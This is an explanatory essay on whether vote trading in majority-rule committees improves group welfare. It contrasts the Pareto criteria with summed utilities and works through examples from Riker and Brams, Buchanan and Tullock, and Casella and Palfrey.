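# Does vote trading make a group better off? Pareto efficiency, the sum of utilities, and why they disagree

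## Majority votes, traded votes and strength of preference

Vote trading, or logrolling, is the exchange of a vote on one issue for another voter's vote on a different issue, and it is common in legislatures and committees. The topic belongs to social choice theory, which deals with how groups turn their members' votes or preferences into one decision, and to welfare economics, which asks when one state of affairs is better than another for the people in it. Trading appeals to voters because they can give up influence where they have little at stake and gain it where they have a lot, but the results also affect everyone else. Economists and political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about whether trading makes the group better off, and the answer depends largely on how they define "better off".

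A well-known American case dates from 1790, when the House of Representatives had repeatedly voted down Alexander Hamilton's plan for the federal government to take over the states' debts. Jefferson's *Memorandum on the Compromise of 1790*, probably written in 1792, describes a dinner he gave for Hamilton and James Madison, at which the company thought of placating the southern states by moving the capital to the Potomac. Two congressmen with districts on the river, White and Lee, then changed sides on the debts, and their votes carried the measure. The memorandum's modern editor thinks that Jefferson misremembered some details but that nobody doubts the main events. The debt plan and the move of the capital bound all the states, including those whose members had no part in the bargain.

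Vote trading has long had a bad name. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Riker and Brams, 1973) collects dictionary citations that show "logrolling" used as a political insult from 1812 onwards, though the word carried no disapproval when it meant neighbours clearing land together.

### The voting model

In the standard model, as presented in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2018), a committee of N voters decides K issues. N is odd, so no vote can tie. Each issue is a yes-or-no proposal, and the committee votes on them one at a time by simple majority. A proposal passes if at least (N + 1)/2 of the N votes on it are in favour. Every voter starts with one vote on each issue.

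The value that voter i puts on issue k passing is z(i,k), which is positive if i wants the issue to pass and negative if i wants it to fail. Failure is worth 0 to everyone. Voter i's total utility is the sum of z(i,k) over the issues that pass.

Adding up values issue by issue assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that the value of a result on one issue does not depend on the results on the others. A voter who wants a new bridge only if the committee also funds the road to it does not fit the model. A voter with separable preferences can do no better, whatever the others do, than to vote yes where z(i,k) is positive and no where it is negative. Issue-by-issue majority voting belongs to a family of rules that are strategy-proof on separable preferences, as Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti note in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026). This means that no voter acting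 alone can gain by misreporting a preference, although two voters acting together might.

Casella and Palfrey picture votes as paper ballots, each marked with the issue it can be cast on. In a vote trade, two or more voters swap ballots before the voting starts, and whoever holds a ballot casts it. Because the ballots have changed hands, nobody can go back on the deal. Votes can be exchanged only for other votes, so a trade needs at least two issues. In a vote market, voters instead buy and sell votes for money or some other good they value, so a single issue is enough. Something similar to trading happens when a party combines many policies in one platform and voters accept the parts they dislike to get the part they care about. Buchanan and Tullock, the economists who made vote trading central to the theory of majority rule, called this implicit logrolling. Below, "vote trade" always means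 an explicit exchange of votes for votes.

### Intensity, ordinal utility and cardinal utility

The absolute value of z(i,k) is voter i's intensity on issue k, or how much the voter gains or loses from the result. A majority vote counts only the sign of z(i,k), so a voter with a value of −40 cancels out a voter with a value of 1. Buchanan and Tullock called this a serious defect in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter available online as Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*. They wrote that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter carry equal weight, although both could gain if the opponent were free to offer the supporter something in exchange.

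A separate question is how much information the numbers z(i,k) contain. Ordinal utility records only the order in which a voter ranks the outcomes. With K issues there are 2<sup>K</sup> possible outcomes, one for each combination of passing and failing, and an ordinal utility function gives higher numbers to the outcomes the voter ranks higher. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well. Cardinal utility also records the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes. For example, it can show that moving from third place to second matters twice as much to a voter as moving from second to first. This information is preserved only if we change nothing but the unit and the zero point, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

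Even with cardinal utility, each voter's utility is measured on a separate scale. We can say that one voter's gain is half as large as another's loss only if the two scales share a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists such "unit comparisons" as an assumption beyond cardinal measurement.

### Three voters, two issues

The example used throughout has three voters and two issues, X and Y. Voter 1 values the issues at (a, a), where a is 3 or 1, voter 2 at (2, −4), and voter 3 at (−4, 2). The version with a = 3 comes from the first two columns of a six-issue table by Riker and Brams, reprinted in Casella and Macé's (2020) survey of the field, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* The version with a = 1 changes only voter 1's values.

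The four possible outcomes give the voters these utilities:

| Outcome | Voter 1 (a = 3) | Voter 1 (a = 1) | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both pass | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only X passes | 3 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Only Y passes | 3 | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a trade, both issues pass by 2 votes to 1. Voters 1 and 2 vote for X, and voters 1 and 3 vote for Y. Voters 2 and 3 each win the issue they care less about and lose the one they care more about, and each ends up with a utility of −2.

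Now voter 2 gives voter 3 a vote on X, and voter 3 gives voter 2 a vote on Y. Voter 3 casts two votes against X, and voter 2 casts two against Y. Only voter 1 votes for either issue, so both fail by 2 to 1. The three utilities become (0, 0, 0), compared with (6, −2, −2) before the trade for a = 3 and (2, −2, −2) for a = 1.

Voters 2 and 3 only have to rank "neither passes" above "both pass" to see that the deal is good for them, so they do not need cardinal utility. Casella and Palfrey stress that, throughout their theory of trading, changing the intensities would not change the trades as long as every voter's ranking of the outcomes stayed the same.

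Voter 1 also has the same ranking in both versions, preferring both issues passing to just one, whichever it is, and one to neither. The two versions are therefore identical in ordinal terms. Cardinal information about each voter separately does not distinguish them either, because voter 1's numbers for a = 3 are the numbers for a = 1 in units a third the size. The difference between a = 3 and a = 1 is meaningful only if voter 1's unit can be compared with the units of voters 2 and 3.

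### Why both votes have to be pivotal

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result on its issue. Without a trade, voter 2's vote on X and voter 3's vote on Y are both pivotal, and the two voters would not trade if either vote were not pivotal.

To see why, suppose that everyone knows everyone's preferences and that each trader insists on a strict gain. Voter i offers voter j a vote on X in exchange for a vote on Y. If they want the same result on X, j will cast the extra vote as i would have, and the result on X won't change. If they disagree, one vote on X moves from i's side to j's, so the result either stays the same or turns against i. By the same reasoning, the result on Y either stays the same or turns against j. If the result on Y stays the same, i gains nothing from the trade and refuses it. If the result on X stays the same, j refuses for the same reason. Both results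 therefore have to flip, and since only one vote moves on each issue, each traded vote must be pivotal.

All the conditions for a one-for-one swap also follow from this argument. Before the trade, each issue must be decided by one vote, (N + 1)/2 to (N − 1)/2. The traders must disagree on both issues, and each must be on the winning side of the issue where they give up a vote. Each must also have a higher intensity on the issue they gain than on the one they give up, as voters 2 and 3 do (4 against 2).

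Adding two voters can prevent this trade. If voters 4 and 5 both favour X but split on Y, X passes by 4 to 1 and Y by 3 to 2 before the swap. After it, X still passes, by 3 to 2, but Y fails. Voter 2 gains, but voter 3 gives up Y for nothing and falls from −2 to −4, so voter 3 would refuse the trade.

Casella and Macé credit the observation to Riker and Brams and state it as a lemma for trades between pairs of voters. Larger trades can include some votes that are not pivotal, but at least some of the votes traded must be pivotal if everyone in the trade is to gain. In an experiment by Casella and Palfrey that the survey describes, a large share of the trades involved votes that were not pivotal and had no effect on anyone's payoff. Participants tended to accumulate votes on the issues they valued most, whether or not the votes made a difference, which Casella and Macé tentatively interpret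 as prudence.

Prudence makes sense for voters who do not know how the others will vote. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, models voters who know only the probability distribution from which everyone's values come. Take a voter with values u₁ and u₂ on two issues, who is thinking of giving up a vote on issue 2 for a partner's vote on issue 1. The trade helps if the partner disagrees about issue 1 (event A) and the partner's vote turns out to be the swing vote there (event C). It hurts if the partner disagrees about issue 2 (event B) and the voter's own vote turns out to be the swing vote there (event D). The expected gain is

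2|u₁| · P(A) · P(C given A) − 2|u₂| · P(B) · P(D given B).

The 2s appear because Jones counts a failed issue as −u instead of 0. If failure were worth 0, they would drop out. In this setting a voter is pivotal only with some probability, so two voters can sensibly agree to a swap that turns out to change neither result, or to change only one and leave one of the traders worse off.

### The voter who was not asked

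When a baker swaps a loaf for a farmer's eggs, the neighbours' breakfasts stay the same. A vote trade can affect people who take no part in it, because a vote is useful only through the result it helps to bring about, and that result applies to everyone. In the example, voter 1 is a bystander, someone who takes no part in the trade but is affected by it. Voter 1 casts the same two ballots the same way as before, yet goes from winning both issues to losing both, and from a utility of 2a to 0.

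Voter 2 compares a loss of 2 on X with a gain of 4 on Y, and voter 3 compares a loss of 2 on Y with a gain of 4 on X. Neither considers a, so the trade would be just as attractive to them if a were 100.

Vote trades affect bystanders, and Casella and Macé point out that these side effects, which economists call externalities, can be good as well as bad. When a one-for-one swap of pivotal votes overturns the result on an issue, the bystanders who lose on that issue outnumber those who gain by exactly one, whatever the size of the committee. Before the trade, (N + 1)/2 voters were on the winning side, and one of them gave the vote away, which leaves (N − 1)/2 bystanders who lose. The other side had (N − 1)/2 voters, including the one who received the vote, which leaves (N − 3)/2 bystanders who gain. With 11 voters, five bystanders lose and four gain. This count doesn't measure how much any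 of them cares about the issue.

An example of Casella and Palfrey's with five voters shows the effects mixing within a single person:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue A | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Issue B | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Both issues initially pass by 3 to 2. Voters 3 and 4 then swap votes so that both issues fail, and each of these two voters goes from −1 to 0. Voter 1 loses 2 on issue A but gains 1 on issue B, and voter 2 loses 2 on issue B but gains 1 on issue A. Voter 5 loses on both and drops from 3 to 0. In this example, the voters left out of the first swap can undo its effect, because voters 1 and 2 can now make a swap that passes both issues again.

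In the three-voter example, voter 1 has no way to bargain back from the trade. Voter 3 now holds two of the three votes on X and would be worse off in any outcome where X passes. Voter 2 likewise holds two votes on Y and would be worse off if Y passed. If voter 1 had foreseen the trade, voter 1 could have tried offering voter 2 a vote against Y in return for voter 2's continued support for X. With only X passing, voter 2 would get 2 instead of 0, and voter 1 would still get *a*. But the traders in Riker and Brams's model judge each deal as if the voting came immediately after it. Judged that way, voter 1 already has everything before the trade and so has no reason to bargain.

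So the trade goes through. Voters 2 and 3 gain 2 each, while voter 1 loses 6 in one version of the example and 2 in the other. The three voters' total utility therefore falls by 2 in the first version and rises by 2 in the second.

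## Pareto improvement and Pareto efficiency

Adding up the three voters' utilities requires a common unit. Many economists have preferred to avoid needing one by using a criterion from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It has two forms that are easy to confuse. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

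Let u<sub>i</sub>(x) be voter i's utility from outcome x. Moving from y to x is a Pareto improvement if u<sub>i</sub>(x) ≥ u<sub>i</sub>(y) for every voter i, and u<sub>i</sub>(x) > u<sub>i</sub>(y) for at least one. An outcome is efficient if no other available outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. Both definitions compare a voter's utility only with the same voter's utility in another outcome, so each voter's ranking of the outcomes is enough to apply them.

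### Judging a change and judging an outcome

Buchanan and Tullock separate the two tests in chapter 12 of *The Calculus of Consent*, available online as Econlib's *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*. They call both changes and situations "Pareto-optimal", but they warn that a move from an inefficient situation to an efficient one need not pass the test for changes. They show this with a diagram, but an example with money works just as well. Suppose two people could share up to $8, each cares only about their own money, and they now have $2 each because the rest is wasted. Moving to $3 each is a Pareto improvement, although the result is still inefficient. Moving to $4 each is also an improvement, and the result is efficient. A split of $7 and $1 is efficient too, since neither person can gain without taking from the other. But moving there from $2 each is not an improvement,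 because one person loses $1.

This matters for interpreting a theorem about vote trading. Casella and Macé report that if groups of voters of any size may trade, some sequence of trades always leads to an allocation of votes from which nobody wants to trade further, and that the outcome there is Pareto efficient. If it were not, the whole committee could agree on another trade. But some voters may still be worse off than before trading began. The group may have gone from $2 each to the split of $7 and $1.

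### Why economists adopted the tests

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, welfare economists mostly added up utilities. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, describes how that approach fell out of favor in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. Robbins wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". From the 1940s onwards, a "new welfare economics" relied on the Pareto comparison alone.

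The Pareto comparison survived Robbins's attack because it depends only on whether anyone objects. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* explains that unanimity requires neither cardinal measurement nor comparison of one person's happiness with another's. If every member of a committee prefers one outcome to another, we can call the first better for the committee without knowing how much any member gains.

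Sen thinks the economists of the 1930s criticized adding up utilities for an odd reason. He would have found it natural to object that the sum ignores how utility is distributed. They instead rejected comparisons of one person's gains with another's losses, which left them with even less information for judging a distribution.

### Buchanan and Tullock's argument for trading

Buchanan and Tullock accepted the ban on interpersonal comparisons and still thought they could defend vote trading. Their argument, in chapter 10 of their book, starts from the complaint that majority voting gives a passionate opponent and a lukewarm supporter equal weight. From there it has roughly these steps:

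1. An exchange between the two makes both of them better off, judged by their own preferences.
2. A change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.
3. So a ban on exchanges blocks improvements.

They conclude that, under "the strict Pareto rules", almost any voting system that allows such exchanges is better than one that weights all preferences equally on each issue.

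Step 2 does not follow from step 1. Step 1 is about two people and step 2 is about everyone, and nothing in the argument rules out losses to the other voters. Buchanan and Tullock write of gains to "both groups", meaning the people who feel strongly and the people who barely care. The argument would work if the minority who feel strongly compensated every member of the majority, because every voter would then be part of the trade. But Buchanan and Tullock also say that the minority has to give up only enough to detach marginal voters from the majority, so the measure's other supporters lose it and receive nothing in return.

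One of their examples shows how strict the Pareto standard is. They imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. They think it might pass in a national referendum but would never get through Congress, because the minority's representatives would promise support on other measures in return for votes against it. Most readers will be glad that the proposal fails, but some of its lukewarm supporters get nothing in return and are slightly worse off than if it had passed, so its defeat is not a Pareto improvement. Anyone who approves of the bargain on welfare grounds has to make an interpersonal comparison and judge that the minority's gain outweighs those small losses.

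The simplest kind of trade is a one-for-one swap between fully informed voters. If everyone cares at least a little about both issues, the first such swap in a committee of any size makes at least one bystander worse off, so it cannot be a Pareto improvement. The swap overturns two majority decisions. Each majority contains more than half the committee, so at least one person belongs to both. That person was winning on both issues before the swap and loses on both after it. They cannot be one of the traders, because each trader was in the minority on the issue they wanted to change.

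The same reasoning shows that a Pareto improvement on plain majority voting must overturn at least three results. Overturning one result hurts everyone in its majority, and overturning two hurts anyone who belongs to both majorities. With three or more issues, there may be nobody who belongs to all the majorities.

### The township and the three-person game

Buchanan and Tullock knew that bargains impose costs on outsiders. Their main example, which Tullock had already used in a 1959 article, is a township of 100 farmers. Four or five farmers depend on each local road. Any farmer can propose a repair, the whole township votes on it, and everyone shares the cost through a general tax.

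If the farmers vote selfishly and do not trade, no road ever gets repaired, because the many who would only pay for a repair outvote the few who use the road. Trading gets roads repaired, but it can also lead to repairs that cost more than they are worth. Suppose that 51 of the township's 100 farmers agree to support repairs to one another's roads. A $100 repair costs each farmer $1, so the 51 pay $51 and the other 49 pay the rest. As a group, the 51 gain from any repair worth more than $51 to the people on that road, even though the township spends $100 on it.

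No such group of 51 is secure, because the other 49 can offer two of its members excellent roads for changing sides. The new majority is just as vulnerable. Buchanan and Tullock expect overlapping bargains in which every farmer gets their own road repaired and also pays for repairs agreed in bargains they weren't part of. They conclude that every road ends up in better condition, and at greater expense, than the farmers living along it would rationally choose if they paid the full cost.

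Buchanan and Tullock compare this with a township in which each farmer votes on every road by the standard they would want for all roads, including their own. Majority voting then keeps all roads at the median farmer's preferred standard. They call this arrangement "Kantian" and judge that almost all the farmers would be better off under it than with trading. A few who want very good roads might prefer the trading outcome, so even here not everyone loses from trading. But compared with selfish voting and no trade, trading at least gets the roads repaired. Whether trading helps the township therefore depends on how the farmers would otherwise vote.

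People outside a vote trade can also gain from it. In a footnote, Buchanan and Tullock imagine Westerners who each want a water project for their own area, Easterners who strongly favour water development in general, and Southerners who do not care. The Westerners get their projects approved by trading votes, and the Easterners should welcome the result.

In the three-person game in chapter 12, each person starts with 1/3 of a unit of wealth. A majority of two can tax all of it and spend half a unit repairing each of their own roads, but the repairs are worth only 5/6 of what they cost. Each member of the majority ends up with 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, a gain of 1/12, while the third person loses the full 1/3. Total wealth falls from 1 to 5/6. The two will vote for the plan as long as the repairs are worth more than 2/3 of their cost.

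This move is not a Pareto improvement, since the third person loses everything. Buchanan and Tullock also classify the new situation as inefficient, because a different division of the original unit, such as (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), would be better for all three. But to reach that division, the third person would have to pay the others to drop the plan. If nobody can transfer money and the only alternative is to leave everyone with 1/3, (5/12, 5/12, 0) is efficient, because undoing the plan would hurt the two winners. Whether an outcome is efficient therefore depends on which alternatives are possible, and adding alternatives can make an efficient outcome inefficient.

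If the repairs were worth exactly what they cost, the majority could move the group to (1/2, 1/2, 0) without any waste. This division is efficient, as is every division of the full unit, even though it leaves one person with nothing. The move is not a Pareto improvement, because that person is worse off than at the start. Buchanan and Tullock also consider the game before anyone knows who will be in the minority. With equal chances, each person can expect 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as at the start. With the wasteful repairs, each can expect only 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, so all three would do better not to play.

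Buchanan and Tullock blame these losses on majority rule, which forces minorities to accept decisions without compensation. They point out that even without trading, an average voter would lose nearly half the decisions in a series of referendums. They argue that only a rule of unanimity guarantees that every collective decision is a Pareto improvement, though they accept that unanimous agreement takes more time and effort to negotiate. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only trading hurts bystanders, but it doesn't justify the claim in chapter 10 that allowing trades under majority rule is an improvement by Pareto's standard. If trades needed unanimous consent, voter 1 in the two-issue example would veto the swap.

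### A case in which everyone gains

Casella and Macé give a simple case in which majority voting does leave mutual gains unused. There are n voters and n projects. Each voter has one favourite project, which is worth H to them and costs every other voter L. In separate votes every project fails by n − 1 to 1, and everyone gets 0. If all the projects pass, each voter gains H from one of them and loses L on each of the others, so everyone is better off if

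H > (n − 1)L.

With three voters, H = 3 and L = 1, the condition holds because 3 is greater than 2. Leaving out outcomes that differ only in which voter is which, the possible results are:

| Projects that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 1's | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter 1's and voter 2's | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Passing all three projects is a Pareto improvement on passing none. Of the eight possible outcomes, only the one in which nothing passes is inefficient, and majority voting produces that outcome. Buchanan and Tullock's argument works here as they intended.

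All three voters can reach (1, 1, 1) by trading in a ring. Voter 1 gives voter 2 a vote on voter 2's project, voter 2 gives voter 3 a vote on voter 3's project, and voter 3 gives voter 1 a vote on voter 1's project. Each voter then holds two of the three votes on their own project, so all three projects pass.

But voters 1 and 2 do better if they leave voter 3 out and swap votes only with each other. Their two projects then pass, and they get 2 each instead of 1, while voter 3 falls to −2. This outcome is Pareto efficient, but it is not a Pareto improvement on the starting point because voter 3 is worse off. Voters may therefore pass up a trade that benefits everyone for one that benefits a bare majority more.

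If a bare majority of (n + 1)/2 voters passes only its own members' projects, each member gains when H is greater than (n − 1)L/2. Passing every voter's project benefits everyone only when H is greater than (n − 1)L. When H lies between these values, the majority gains from its own bargain, but every voter would lose if all the projects passed. This range widens as the group grows, and with 101 voters and a majority of 51, it runs from 50L to 100L.

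Repeated voting can sustain a wider bargain. In a model by Carrubba and Volden that Casella and Macé describe, legislators repeatedly vote on one another's projects, and anyone who breaks the bargain can expect the others to vote down their projects later. Legislators keep to the bargain if they are patient enough. In laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy, participants voted on the issues in sequence and cooperated only partly. They approved the early issues more often than the later ones, when fewer votes remained to repay a favour or punish a refusal.

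### The two-issue example

The swap between voters 2 and 3 changes the utilities from (2a, −2, −2) to (0, 0, 0). Voters 2 and 3 gain but voter 1 loses, so the swap is not a Pareto improvement. Reversing it would not be a Pareto improvement either, because voters 2 and 3 would lose.

No move from one of the four possible outcomes to another is a Pareto improvement, so all four are efficient and the efficiency test doesn't help to choose between them. Voter 1's single favourite outcome is both issues passing, voter 2's is only X passing, and voter 3's is only Y passing. Each of these outcomes is efficient because any move away from it makes that voter worse off. The outcome in which neither issue passes is also efficient, because voters 2 and 3 would lose if both passed, voter 3 would lose if only X passed, and voter 2 would lose if only Y passed.

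This holds for any positive a, since the Pareto tests use only the rankings.

Efficiency is even less selective in larger committees. In Jones's example, 11 voters have values on two issues that are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and are all independent of one another. For any pair of outcomes, each voter is as likely to prefer one as the other, so the chance that all 11 prefer a particular one is 1 in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 1 in 2,048. The four outcomes form 12 ordered pairs, so the chance that any of them is inefficient is at most 12 in 2,048, or about 0.6%. The chance would be higher if the voters had similar interests, because they would agree more often. But when their interests are unrelated, almost every outcome is efficient, so we learn almost nothing about an outcome from knowing that it is efficient.

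### Restraint or defect?

Ferejohn (1974), in *Sour Notes on the Theory of Vote Trading*, complained that the subject had plenty of intuitive arguments and worked examples but few general theorems. He was also strict about what counts as a gain. In a passage that Jones quotes, he wrote that if the economist Dennis Mueller meant something other than Pareto improvement by welfare, it was "not possible to decide the question" of whether trading produces welfare gains.

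This position is partly right. The outcomes in the two-issue example differ in who wins, and we cannot tell from the three voters' rankings whether voter 1's loss is larger than the gains of voters 2 and 3. Ranking the outcomes for the group requires a further judgement, which the Pareto tests do not include, about either how much different people care or how a committee should treat its members. Buchanan and Tullock present the tests as resting on a very weak ethical postulate that cannot single out one best situation.

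Ferejohn overstates the case, though. The question can have a definite answer once someone specifies another standard and supplies the numbers it needs. Jones, for example, adds up the voters' utilities and finds that trades are usually bad for the group but sometimes good. A critic can reject the assumption that the utilities share a scale, but that doesn't prove that the question has no answer.

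The restraint also becomes a problem when the committee has to decide whether to allow trading. If it allows only Pareto improvements, voter 1 can block the swap, however little voter 1 cares about X and Y. If the committee had started with neither issue passing, the same rule would have let voters 2 and 3 block the move to both passing. The rule protects whichever outcome came first, though the Pareto criterion gives no reason to favour it. Sen's objection applies here too, since we cannot assess who should get what without weighing conflicting interests, and the Pareto criterion avoids doing so.

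It therefore seems fair to say that the tests mark the limit of what the rankings alone can establish but do not settle whether to permit a trade. An economist who rejects all interpersonal comparisons cannot say that the swap in the example harms the group or that banning it would be wasteful. The rankings alone are enough to compare two outcomes when everyone prefers the same one, and a series of trades can produce such a case. In Riker and Brams's six-issue table, three swaps that each benefit both traders leave all three voters worse off than if nobody had traded.

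## How trades that benefit every trader can leave everyone worse off

Riker and Brams's six-issue table extends the two-issue example with a = 3. Issues X and Y are the same as before, and four more issues follow the same pattern. The last column gives each voter's utility if all six pass.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All six pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
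| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Each issue has two supporters and one opponent, so without trading, all six pass and every voter gets 2. Three swaps then defeat two issues each. Voters 2 and 3 make the same swap on X and Y as before. Voter 1 then gives voter 2 a vote on W in return for a vote on Z. Finally, voter 1 gives voter 3 a vote on V in return for a vote on T.

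| | Issues that still pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After 2 and 3 swap on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 swap on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 swap on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each swap, both traders give up an issue worth 2 to them and defeat one that would have lowered their utility by 4, so each gains 2. The bystander loses two issues worth 3 each. Every voter trades twice and is the bystander once, so each voter's net change is 2 + 2 − 6 = −2.

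The committee has also moved from an efficient outcome to an inefficient one. Each issue that passes adds 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 to the sum of the three utilities, which cannot exceed 6, so nobody could get more than 2 without someone else getting less than 2.

Riker and Brams called this the paradox of vote trading. They had in mind the writing of American tariffs, which the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had studied in 1935. Legislators meant to protect a few deserving industries but ended up protecting industries so indiscriminately that the policy no longer made sense.

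### Why nobody stops trading

Voter 1 cannot escape the loss by refusing to trade. Voters 2 and 3 would still swap votes on X and Y, which would put voter 1 at −4. They could then swap votes on W and V, each giving up 3 to gain 4, and voter 1 would fall to −8. By joining in, voter 1 at least gets back to 0. Riker and Brams call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a choice that leaves them all worse off when everyone makes it.

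No two voters can repair the damage afterwards either. An issue can now pass only if its opponent hands back a vote and loses 4. If voter 1 let T pass in return for voter 2 letting Y pass, they would each lose 4 and gain only 3, while voter 3 would gain 4 without giving anything up.

If we replace every 3 in the table with a 1, all six issues still pass without trading, but each voter gets −2. The same three swaps take the utilities from (−2, −2, −2) to (−4, 0, 0), then to (−2, 2, −2) and finally to (0, 0, 0), so everyone ends up better off. The traders gain as much from each swap as before, but the bystander loses 2 instead of 6. If we write *b* in place of the 3s, each voter gets 2*b* − 4 without trading and 0 after all three swaps, so trading hurts everyone if *b* is above 2 and helps everyone if *b* is below 2.

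In the two-issue example, the change from 3 to 1 left every voter's ranking of the outcomes the same, so it did not affect the results of the Pareto tests. Here the same change reverses each voter's ranking of "all six pass" and "none pass". Every voter is the bystander once, so each can weigh their loss as a bystander against their gains as a trader without comparing their utility with anyone else's.

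Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society and that systematic trading causes the harm. Their table doesn't support the claim about occasional trading. In a single swap, the traders gain 2 each and the bystander loses 6, which looks bad for the group on any scale that treats the three voters alike. In the version with 1s, the single swap leaves somebody worse off than at the start, while the full series benefits everyone. How much the bystanders lose therefore seems to matter more than how often people trade.

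### Replies from the 1970s

The article quickly set off a debate. Tullock and the economist Peter Bernholz exchanged letters with Riker and Brams in the *American Political Science Review* in December 1974, and Schwartz continued the discussion in *Vote trading and Pareto efficiency* (1975). Koehler argued in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox* (1975) that trading requires the same preferences as a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

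Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, examined vote trading under the unanimity rule that Buchanan and Tullock had praised. They found a paradox there too, but in this one the bystander gains and the traders lose.

Suppose the values are those in the original table and an issue needs all three votes to pass. Each issue has one opponent, who blocks it, so all six fail and everyone gets 0. If voters 2 and 3 swap votes so that X and Y pass, each of them gains 2 on one issue and loses 4 on the other, while voter 1 gains 6. If all three pairs made swaps like this, everyone would get 2. But no pair has a reason to make one, because both traders would lose 2 overall and only the third voter would gain. A single package of all six issues would get all three votes, so the obstacle is that the voters bargain in pairs.

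Uslaner and Davis thought the paradox was inescapable except under very restrictive conditions. They also worked out when trading is efficient, given certain assumptions about how utilities vary between voters, and expected legislators in those cases to learn to escape the paradox.

Their evidence for such learning is thin. They cite interviews by Herbert Asher, in which 15 of 22 new members of the House of Representatives (68%) and 17 of 21 longer-serving members (81%) said they would trade votes. The samples are small, and being willing to trade doesn't show that a member can tell a good trade from a harmful one.

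### When larger groups can trade

Casella and Palfrey let a group of any size, not just a pair, exchange any number of votes, as long as every member would be strictly better off if the committee voted immediately afterwards. An allocation of votes is stable if no group can make such a trade. Riker and Brams, and later Ferejohn, had suspected that trading could reach a stable allocation only under tight restrictions, such as allowing only pairs to trade. Casella and Palfrey disproved this with the theorem mentioned earlier, that some sequence of trades always reaches a stable allocation.

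The proof uses a number that they call a voter's score. If v(i,k) is the number of votes that voter i holds on issue k, then

score of voter i = the sum over all issues k of |z(i,k)| · v(i,k).

In the six-issue table, every voter starts with a score of 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 18. In each swap, both traders give up a vote on an issue of intensity 2 and gain one on an issue of intensity 4, so their scores rise by 2 and the bystander's stays the same. There are only three votes on each issue, so no score can exceed 3 × 18 = 54, and a series of such swaps has to end. After the three swaps, every voter's score has risen to 22, but every voter's utility has fallen from 2 to 0. The score helps prove that trading can stop, but it does not measure how well the voters are doing.

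Larger trades complicate the proof because they can lower a trader's score. Casella and Palfrey give the example of a voter who holds one vote on issue A, with intensity 5, and two votes on issue B, with intensity 4. The voter gains by trading both B votes for a second A vote, but the voter's score falls from 13 to 10.

They deal with this in three steps:

1. If a trade overturns a result that had a margin of more than one vote, the group can arrange the trade so that the new margin is exactly one. The number of issues with wide margins then falls each time, so such trades must run out.
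2. In every other trade, the group can arrange the exchange so that the score of any one chosen member rises. The proof always chooses the member with the lowest number.
3. Voter 1's score therefore rises in every trade of this kind that voter 1 joins, and since the score has a ceiling, voter 1 can join only finitely many. Apart from the wide-margin trades, voter 2's score can fall only in trades that include voter 1, so voter 2's trades must run out too. The same argument then applies to voter 3 and to everyone else.

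If trading stops, the final outcome is efficient, since the whole committee would otherwise trade again. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that trading will stop. Casella and Palfrey describe seven voters and four issues. Voters 1 to 4 each value a different issue at 2 and the other three at −1, while voters 5 to 7 value every issue at 1. All four issues pass by 4 to 3, which gives voters 1 to 4 a utility of −1 each. These four then agree to a joint exchange that defeats all the issues, and each rises to 0. Next, voters 1 and 2 swap back the votes on their own two issues. They rise to 1, while voters 3 and 4 fall to −2. Voters 3 and 4 respond by swapping back their votes, and all four voters return to −1. Every trade benefited everyone who took part, but the committee is back where it started. If each trade is chosen at random, and every beneficial trade has some chance of being chosen, the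 committee will eventually reach a stable allocation with probability 1.

Trading always stops if only pairs may trade and they exchange only the votes they need to change results. But it may stop at an inefficient outcome such as (0, 0, 0), because no pair can make the trade that would return all three voters to a better one. If the whole committee could trade too, all three voters would hand back their votes and return to (2, 2, 2), where voters 2 and 3 would again want to swap votes on X and Y.

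Casella and Macé point out that the voters could also have reached an efficient outcome in the six-issue example. After the swap on X and Y, voters 2 and 3 could swap on W and V. Only Z and T then pass, and the utilities are (−8, 5, 5). No pair wants to trade further, and neither does the committee as a whole. Compared with no trade, voters 2 and 3 gain 3 each and voter 1 loses 10. Unlike this outcome, (0, 0, 0) is inefficient, although each voter loses only 2.

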